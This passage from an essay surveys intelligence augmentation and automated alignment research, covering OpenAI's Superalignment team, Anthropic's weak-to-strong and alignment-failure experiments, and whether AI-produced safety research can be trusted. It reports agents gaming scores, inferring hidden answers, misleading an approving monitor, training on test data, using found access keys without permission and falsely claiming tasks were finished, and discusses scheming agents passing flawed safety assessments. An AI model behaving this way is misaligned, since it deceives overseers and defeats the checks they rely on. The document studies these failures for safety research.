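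0.95<sup>40</sup> − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.05.

The benefit is five percentage points at 5 per cent a year and about one percentage point at 10 per cent. These are large effects for a field in which few people work, but they depend heavily on the assumptions. At 20 per cent a year the benefit is only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The calculation also assumes that augmentation will succeed. If it has only a one in five chance of making the world safe, the gain at 5 per cent a year falls to one percentage point.

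His second argument is that a pause only delays the danger unless it produces a lasting solution. If augmentation is the only such solution, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause a year longer. One critic in the alignment field sees the same delay as a reason not to rely on augmentation. He thinks the chance of getting enough time is so low that anyone who does is accepting a low chance of survival.

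The prospect of smarter people might also weaken the case for building AGI at all, because they could cure diseases and invent new technology without the same danger. Benson-Tilsen expects this effect to be small, since many people who work on AI want money, power or status and would find another justification.

### Medical harm, access and the law

If a simple genetic change made people smarter without drawbacks, evolution would probably have spread it already. The overview calls this Algernon's law, after Daniel Keyes's story about a mouse whose enhanced intelligence does not last. The law has exceptions, because a brain that uses more energy is no longer the disadvantage it was when food was scarce, and natural selection has not removed every harmful mutation. But it is still a good reason to expect side effects from any large change, which is why Benson-Tilsen does not want to go beyond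 seven standard deviations.

The child would bear most of the medical risk. Wrong chemical marks could disrupt development, and editing tools can damage DNA in places that nobody checks. Some harms might appear only decades later, after many other parents had used the same method. An embryo can't consent to these risks. Benson-Tilsen answers that designers could also choose variants that favour health and sanity, which might reduce the harm but would not replace consent.

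Proposals differ on who would get access. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a well-designed institution slowly augmenting a small team of people with a record of altruism, and they think it is reasonable to worry that such a team might seize power. Benson-Tilsen assumes that everyone would have access, because he considers it impractical and unethical to reserve augmentation for people judged to be good. In the first part of his series, he adds that if only a few people are augmented, they may escape the rules that constrain everyone else, whereas wide access would also strengthen the majority that enforces those rules. But IVF is expensive and new methods would cost more at first, so the first people to benefit would probably be rich, even if the long-term aim was equal access.

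Many countries ban heritable gene editing. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would use it to create a pregnancy, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for his experiment. Benson-Tilsen is optimistic that the law will change once the separate techniques are proven safe, because almost the same technology could prevent disease, which many more parents want. Methods for enhancing adults have less of this support. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* says academic institutions put many obstacles in the way of research that aims to take people above normal ability, which is partly why he left a doctorate in neuroscience. He came to expect substantial enhancement in 50 to 75 years.

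A ban in one country might also move the work elsewhere. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests a small, advanced country, such as Singapore or Costa Rica, which might be more permissive towards a large investment. Moving there could save years, but parents and children would have fewer protections.

### What would the smarter people do?

People with high IQs do not always have good judgement. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimates that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the risks from AI. The commenter concludes that intelligence may do little for strategic competence, in which case augmentation could create harder problems without making anyone better at choosing which to solve. Benson-Tilsen similarly describes a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, and who would be much less dangerous with an adult's self-control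 as well.

His answer relies partly on augmenting many people. Nobody knows how to increase wisdom, persistence or philosophical insight directly, but some of the people made highly intelligent would also have these qualities by chance. This works only if the combination is not too rare. If one augmented person in a thousand had everything alignment research required, a team of twenty would almost certainly contain nobody suitable, while a cohort of a hundred thousand would contain about a hundred suitable people.

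Many people in the same cohort might prefer to build AI. AI companies offer high salaries, status and interesting technical problems, while nobody reliably rewards people for preventing a distant disaster. Benson-Tilsen worries most about exploratory research into new kinds of AI. Smarter people would speed up this research more than they would speed up large training runs, because it depends more on difficult ideas. Governments would also find it harder to control, because researchers can do it on ordinary computers. He lists these as possible dangers without accepting all of them, and he still favours augmentation.

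Benson-Tilsen also lists the possibility that unaligned AGI arrives before alignment is solved even if augmented people speed up both equally. Suppose that at today's pace unaligned AGI would take 20 years and solving alignment would take 40. If smarter researchers doubled both speeds, unaligned AGI would still come first, and it would arrive in 10 years instead of 20.

Benson-Tilsen responds to this with a reversal test. Few people believe that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest. A defender of the status quo can answer that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could be harmful. The test also concerns a change in everyone's intelligence, while an early programme would affect only some people.

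A better argument is that alignment and capabilities research need intelligence in different ways. Companies can develop more capable AI by trial and error, because most failed experiments do little harm. People may get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, so they would need to understand the problem in advance. Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter researchers in AI companies would see the danger sooner, though he admits that very intelligent people can deceive themselves.

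But he also suggests that capabilities research benefits from large numbers of fairly clever people, while alignment mainly needs extremely clever ones. If so, it matters a lot which kind of augmentation arrives first. Suppose again that a random tenth of children gained 7.5 IQ points. That would add about 220 people with an IQ of at least 130 for each person it added with an IQ of at least 160. Embryo selection on a large scale would therefore give AI companies many more capable engineers, but alignment very few of the exceptional thinkers Yudkowsky hopes for.

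## What have automated alignment researchers achieved?

Emulated and genetically engineered researchers are decades away on most forecasts. Automated alignment researchers already exist for at least some kinds of task, and most of the evidence about what they can do comes from two experiments at Anthropic in 2026. The experiments continue work that began at OpenAI, where a team set up to automate alignment research lasted less than a year.

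### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever explained how they would make sure their automated alignment researcher was aligned before using vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They wanted a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge, in which AI systems would help evaluate other AI systems. They would then search the trained system automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their checks caught them.

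OpenAI promised the project 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. According to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the team never received anything close to that. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more graphics processors. One said that nobody had specified whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year or 5 per cent a year. These sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams.

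Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another safety researcher, had also left OpenAI by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Both he and Leike co-authored the paper on Anthropic's first experiment, which addresses a problem the Superalignment team wrote about in December 2023.

### The companies' current plans

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and argues that such a system could also work on safety and alignment. OpenAI's 2023 plan was for an automated researcher dedicated to alignment, whereas the new system would be a general AI researcher that does alignment research among other things, so its contribution to alignment depends more on how OpenAI chooses to use it.

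In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), ranks building this automated researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the company's most urgent work. He also believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer.

Google DeepMind's safety team has automated parts of its work. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, mention agents that compare two versions of a model and report how a safety technique changed its behaviour. The team also works on aligning current Gemini models, partly because their near-future successors may drive AI research. Shah and Farquhar give no date for automating alignment research as a whole.

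Anthropic says that if Claude becomes better at alignment research than the best people, the company might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People train AI systems partly by judging which answers are better. Weak-to-strong supervision is an experiment that uses two AI models to imitate the situation people will face once the systems are more capable than their human judges. A weak model labels the training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers want to know how far the stronger model can surpass the weak one by drawing on abilities it already has.

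They measure this with the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

Here *W* is the teacher's accuracy, *S* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher's labels, and *C* is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student could reach 80 per cent with correct labels. If the student reaches 65 per cent with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.25. A score of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

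In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to AI agents. Both models were small. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

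Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had an isolated workspace with training tools and the code for the earlier methods. The agents could post findings on a shared forum, exchange code and send predictions to a server that returned a score. Nobody gave them a fixed procedure. Within five days, after 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

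Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then continued with all of them in smaller steps, and scored 0.68. Another scored 0.93, partly by showing the student each pair of replies in both orders and rewarding confident choices that did not depend on the order. A third, which Wen and colleagues call "alien", kept only the examples whose labels were consistent with which conversations the student treated as similar. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. This gives some support to Leike's view that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one, though only for methods that a computer had already scored.

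The comparison with people was uneven. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh as many as the agents. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents started with the code for those methods and were free to invent new ones. An advocate of automation could reply that its benefit is precisely that $18,000 buys seven times as many hours.

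A more serious problem is that the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked. They could not see the answers to the test data, but after enough scored submissions they were in effect tuning their methods to that test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which makes the results on other tasks more informative than the 0.97.

### Did the winning methods work elsewhere?

The team applied two of the agents' methods for the chat task to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and whether computer programs were correct. The team could adjust the methods' settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but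 made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, using Anthropic's training systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The method needs the untrained model to show clear preferences between answers, and on Anthropic's data these preferences were too weak. The team suspects it measured them badly, because it tried only the simplest way of asking the model to choose.

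The technical report identifies the method tested as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective method. Nobody has reported whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a commercial model. The failure is still a reason for caution, because Wen and colleagues found that their agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

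### Nine agents with the same idea

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using tools to look inside the student or giving some training examples more weight than others. They also ran nine agents without directions. These soon settled on a few similar approaches and made much less progress, though they still nearly tripled the human score.

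The team measured the loss of variety by sorting the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculating the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of agents working on family *i*. Nine agents in nine different families have an entropy of about 3.2 bits, and nine agents in one family have an entropy of zero. Without directions the entropy fell quickly, and with them it did not.

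This is the hundred-Einsteins problem on a small scale, and a few words to each agent were enough to reduce it. More detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. In early trials, they did much worse when they had to pick from a long list of specific ideas Claude had written in advance, partly because most of the ideas came from a few families. A fixed sequence of steps also hurt their performance. Agents without one first ran experiments that needed little compute to check whether an idea's main assumption was true, and only then started a full training run.

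### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some noticed patterns in the data that revealed the right answers, so the student no longer needed its teacher. Others repeated the same training many times and kept the result that scored best by chance, or used the server's replies to infer some of the hidden answers.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But Wen and colleagues had predicted none of the tricks before they ran the agents, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and code also worked on the harder questions the team had included to test whether a method generalised. The team therefore recommends testing every method on completely new data, as it did with the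 two methods it transferred.

### Ten ways for a model to misbehave

A second experiment, from August 2026, was closer to the everyday work of making a chatbot safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they chose three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or situations.

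The agents' score on one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63 per cent but the geometric mean is 43 per cent. A method that fails to improve one benchmark gets zero. This scoring discourages agents from doing very well on one benchmark while neglecting the others.

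For each behaviour, the work went as follows:

1. Four agents searched the research literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five other agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, each read the survey and the results so far, then chose a method to try.
3. Each agent wrote a short paper explaining its method. It could not change the paper afterwards to fit the results.
4. A monitoring agent read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
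5. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
6. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 6 for up to 48 hours, usually trying 150 to 220 methods in total. An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each behaviour.

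| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, says things it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request if the user disguises it | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
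| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% |

Chen and colleagues kept one further benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents. The highest-scoring method improved on the untrained model in all ten hidden tests. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every case when an AI auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation and an AI judge graded the replies. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of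 tests seems to have been important.

These results are stronger than those of the April experiment, but the safer models lost some ability. Scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The model with the largest safety improvement, which was on reward hacking, lost ten points on school mathematics. The team had a rule to reject methods that damaged a model's abilities, but the tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the rule excludes a collapse in ability but does not certify that ability is unchanged. Anthropic's August summary says only that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", while the revised paper says more cautiously that the fixes "largely" preserved capabilities.

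### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, averaging 2.5 years, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

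The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and on average they overtook it after 6.4 hours. But the people never saw a score, so they could not find out that an idea had failed, fix it and try again, which is most of what an empirical researcher does. The agents could do this about 150 times for each failure.

Taking the best of so many attempts also rewards luck. If every idea were equally good and scores varied only because of random noise, the best of 150 would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would score only about one standard deviation above it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

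Anthropic's main chart exaggerates the agents' advantage over people. On deception, it shows agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and people closing 20 per cent, but the first number is an average of the best methods from several searches, while the second is an average of all six human ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one. Both methods were based on training the model to answer a question asked under pressure as it would answer the same question without pressure. The agents therefore seem to have done better on deception mainly by refining a good idea, which a person with the same tools might also have done.

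Still, the agents were cheap. At the team's figure of $4 an hour per agent, a full 48-hour search by five agents costs $960, not counting the graphics processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Even if people could match the agents' results by iterating, they would need many more paid hours.

The team also tested whether human ideas help the agents. It started 30 searches from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. In the April experiment, by contrast, varied directions helped a lot. One possible reason is that the ten failures already have well-known remedies, which the agents could find in the survey. Variety matters less if the best-known remedy is also a good one. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods used versions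 of one published technique, which trains the model on its own answers that did not flatter the user.

When the team made agents reject ideas that an AI judge considered unoriginal, the more original method for reducing power seeking did much better in the simulated conversations, but the one for sycophancy did worse. Access to the literature survey and to one another's results did seem to help. In single trials on sycophancy, the agents closed about nine points less of the gap without the survey and six points less without the shared results.

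### Training a commercial model

After the failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4, it was still unclear whether automated researchers could improve a commercial model. Chen and colleagues had an agent, Claude Sonnet 5, work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training examples but not new training methods, and it had to reduce all ten failures at once without making any of them significantly worse.

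In about 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its normal procedure, but the normal procedure has to deal with many problems besides these ten. The agent was also optimising for the same kind of simulated conversation that was used to produce the final score. The result shows that a model can help to align a slightly stronger one when people have already chosen the tests. The two models were only two points apart on the capability index that the team used (156 against 158), so the result is weak evidence of what would happen with a much larger gap.

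### How often did the agents cheat?

After the main searches, a monitor running Claude Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4 per cent). In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The team excluded all 39.

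At a rate of 2.4 per cent per attempt, a search with 150 attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one case of cheating, if attempts were independent. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and could have missed the same things. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most cases, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

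Agents have behaved similarly outside Anthropic. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small model's performance on a chosen benchmark. The benchmarks cover abilities such as mathematics, programming and health advice, so this is capabilities research, but the work closely resembles what Chen and colleagues' agents did. Some agents trained on the test questions, handed in models that other people had already trained, or, without permission, used access keys they had found.

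Both Anthropic experiments tested the company's own models, and in the second, Claude models also served as monitor, auditor and judge. Both teams have published their code, but no outside group appears to have published a replication yet.

### Tasks with a score

In all of these experiments, a computer could score each attempt without human help. Wen and colleagues call such tasks "outcome-gradable", and Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success. Automatic scoring lets agents make up for poor judgement by making many attempts. An agent that can't tell in advance which of 150 ideas is best can try them all without a person having to review each one.

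Wen and colleagues conclude that the scarce skill in alignment research will shift from having ideas to designing tests that agents can optimise without gaming. People did this work in both experiments. Chen and colleagues read through about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered. They could choose only from well-known failures, because someone has to notice a failure before anyone can build a benchmark for it.

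Tests also have to be quick. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. If each attempt took a day instead of 30 minutes of training and a short test, five agents could make ten attempts in 48 hours, and 150 attempts would take them a month. More agents could run more attempts at once, but each agent would still have to wait a day to learn from its last one. Chen and colleagues say alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities for this reason.

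Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually let people train agents to judge work that can't be scored automatically, which includes much of alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automating alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

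## Can automated alignment research be trusted?

The agents in Anthropic's experiments could try hundreds of methods because a program scored every attempt. Nobody has a program that can score a new theory of why AI systems deceive people, or a judgement that a particular model is safe to release. People have to decide whether to believe such work, and automated researchers could produce far more of it than anyone has time to study.

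### Is checking easier than inventing?

Leike's plan relies on research being much easier to check than to do. Many tasks work this way. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but very little time to check. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike notes that sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play nearly as well as the players, and that employers can judge a year's work without spending a year on it.

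His evidence about research comes from peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77 per cent of the decisions, and on 94 per cent for the most highly rated papers.

The 77 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5 per cent of them. If committees with the same acceptance rate agreed on 77 per cent, each would still reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Committees can also agree because they make the same mistake.

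Leike himself gives some counterexamples. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and people who buy food supplements can't check the contents without a laboratory. He also warns that checking gets harder if somebody has hidden a flaw, or if reviewers have to judge a program without running it.

Computer science has a more extreme case. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A reviewer can get around this by rejecting any program that isn't obviously correct and asking for a simpler one. The same policy would work for alignment research if at least one solution is simple enough for reviewers to follow.

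In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. He thinks Christiano believes they are, and says that if he agreed, he would find it sensible to delegate alignment research to AI. Wentworth told a critic that his argument needs only one property of an AI system to be hard to verify, if people's survival depends on that property. Checking research could therefore be far easier than doing it and still not be reliable enough. A reviewer who finds 95 per cent of the flaws in a hundredth of the time the research took may still miss the one that matters.

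Leike has a good reply to anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI. If alignment research were as hard to check as to do, a person who found the solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked. But people reviewing a colleague's research usually also know something about the colleague.

### Judging the work or its author

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone could work through the equations, or look at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and the publisher's review process. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. A superintelligence could, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence coming from it.

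Researchers can usually assume that a colleague is trying to do good work, which is also the main reason to trust an emulation of somebody they know. They have less reason to assume this about an AI system. It may have learned to appeal to its reviewers' prejudices or cheat on their tests, or it may produce work they don't know how to judge. Reviewers already disagree about which human alignment research is good.

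To make up for this, people could use other AI systems to help them examine the work more closely, an approach called scalable oversight. An AI system might divide a hard question into easier ones, or two systems might argue opposite sides while a person decides which side is right. Carlsmith doubts that such methods would let a large group of untrained online workers judge new research in string theory. But he points out that an automated alignment researcher only has to match the best human experts, so its reviewers would not have to evaluate superhuman work.

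People could also learn more about the AI system itself. Suppose they can check its answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train it on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a system trained on level 2 would also do well on level 3. Tools for looking inside a model might also show whether it is trying to give a good answer or only a convincing one.

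### Why Carlsmith would automate experiments first

How much of this help reviewers need depends on the research. Carlsmith sorts it by the methods people have for evaluating it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a measurement improved | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| Normal science | Compare ideas with experiments, or check the mathematics | Finding out whether a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways |
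| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding which dangers a safety plan has to cover |

Research counts as conceptual in this sense only if no experiment or proof can settle the matter before people have to rely on it. Carlsmith excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a great conceptual advance, because people could check the mathematics and test the predictions. He thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in philosophy or forecasting, where disagreements persist. Experiments on AI are also easier than most in biology, since researchers can observe and alter any part of a model and don't have to wait for cells to grow.

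He would therefore automate experimental alignment research first, then use an enormous amount of it to find trustworthy ways of checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results by working with the system. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find mistakes they had missed.

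These tests are informative because people already know the right answers. Philosophy and forecasting have fewer known answers than physics, so the tests are most reliable in the fields least like conceptual alignment research. Carlsmith acknowledges this difficulty and suggests testing models on narrow philosophical questions on which experts agree, or on forecasts of events that happened after a model's training data ends.

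*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a more direct test, in which AI safety researchers would receive AI outputs without knowing they were faulty. If the researchers missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch complicated ones. The author now thinks the design mostly does not work in its current form, though a similar one might. The author is no longer seriously working on it.

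Carlsmith's plan uses AI to make AI trustworthy, which may sound circular. He replies that people don't need to do much physics to build an AI system that can do physics, and similarly may not need major conceptual advances to build one that can do conceptual alignment research. He is cautiously optimistic, but concedes that deciding whether such a system is safe is partly a conceptual task, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

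### How honest research could mislead

That estimate is the subject of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the AI Security Institute. They picture AI development as a series of agents. Many copies of Agent *N* work with people to align Agent *N* + 1, and the project ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent *N* + 1 is not scheming. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent *N* + 1, which then helps assess Agent *N* + 2.

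The project might fail because an agent is scheming already, or because nobody finds a way to align the next one. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside. In the latter, people would at least know that they had failed. They argue that the project could also fail without anyone noticing:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable agent is aligned, because that would mean letting it act where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.
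2. Deciding what these results imply is a fuzzy task, with no clear criterion of success. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, but on others their judgement is systematically wrong.
3. Agents that learn from people's judgements will learn these errors too, and human reviewers will tend to overlook them.
4. Even if every individual result is correct, people or agents may combine the results wrongly.
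5. Developers could therefore deploy a misaligned agent while the evidence seems to show that it is safe.

In most sciences, later work usually corrects errors of judgement. But people may discover a mistake about a superintelligence only by deploying it, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn that humanity may not get a second chance.

Charlie Griffin, also at the AI Security Institute, calls tasks like this "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. For example, the most direct test of a new drug is to give it to patients, but that could kill them. Testing it in a dish is safe but may be misleading. Griffin worries that alignment has no test that is both safe enough and direct enough, whereas poor benchmark scores eventually reveal a bad idea for making AI more capable. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that alignment research may be inherently harder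 to automate than capabilities research, so no amount of effort would remove the difference.

Leike is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he admits that his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although much of its 2025 oversight research focused on them. But he thinks several areas of alignment research now have usable measures of progress. He also expects alignment researchers to understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, because it would be working in their own field. If the system has poor judgement about what to study, it could try many things and repeat the most interesting experiments to confirm the results.

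A reader of the post objected that people can't check an agent's judgement separately from the rest of its research. An agent that writes an experiment's code makes dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to report. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about automated safety testing, where an agent has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a conversation. Chen and colleagues say their experiment was comparatively safe to automate because fixed benchmarks determined whether a fix worked. Such benchmarks leave the agents less discretion, but people still have to decide what a good score implies about a much more capable system.

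### Why an AI's mistakes might be harder to catch

Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to contain more that reviewers cannot find, partly because training rewards agents for work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 90 of which reviewers would notice. Training on the reviewers' verdicts might remove nearly all of the 90 and none of the other ten. The agent would then make about a tenth as many errors, but reviewers would miss almost all of them. Training could even add errors that reviewers miss, if those errors made the work look better.

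Agents may also make mistakes that human researchers rarely make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that this is a test. A reviewer who knew to look for this could fix it in seconds. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for people to notice, so an agent could reveal a test without doing anything that looks careless.

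The amount of research makes the problem worse, since people under pressure to review thousands of papers will read each one less carefully. Later, some arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow at all. Agents may also design the metrics that other agents try to score well on, and a flaw in one of those metrics would affect all the research that used it.

Current models already make many errors on difficult work. When developers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly easily today, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about what will happen once agents work on tasks that are harder to verify.

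AI can also help reviewers. Leike's 2022 post mentions an experiment in which people found 50 per cent more flaws when a model criticised the work for them, though the task was not hard for people. Reviewers might respond to hidden errors by trusting all AI research less. They would then be less likely to approve a dangerous system, but they would learn much less from each paper, so automation would save less time than you would expect from the number of papers.

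### Three tests with one blind spot

Safety assessments can also go wrong even when every result in them is correct. Suppose developers use three tests for misalignment, and each misses it 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss it 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the tests always miss the same cases, all three miss it 10 per cent of the time, and the second and third tests add nothing.

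Suppose the developers thought at first that there was a 20 per cent chance the agent was misaligned, and that an aligned agent always passes. If the agent passes all three tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8),

where *m* is the probability that all three tests miss a misaligned agent. This is about 1 in 4,000 if the tests are independent and 1 in 41 if they share a blind spot. Developers who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the danger about a hundredfold.

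Even a small overlap in what the tests miss matters. Suppose that 1 per cent of misaligned agents have a fault that no test can detect, and that each test still misses 10 per cent of misaligned agents in total, with the other misses independent. Three such tests would all miss the same misaligned agent 1.07 per cent of the time, almost 11 times as often as fully independent tests would. With ten such tests, developers who assumed independence would put the chance of all of them missing at one in ten billion, when it is really about 1 per cent.

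Comparing the tests two at a time might not reveal that their failures overlap. Any two tests could both miss an agent 1 per cent of the time, as independent tests would, while all three also miss it 1 per cent of the time. That is ten times the rate for three independent tests. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research papers can depend on one another in this way too.

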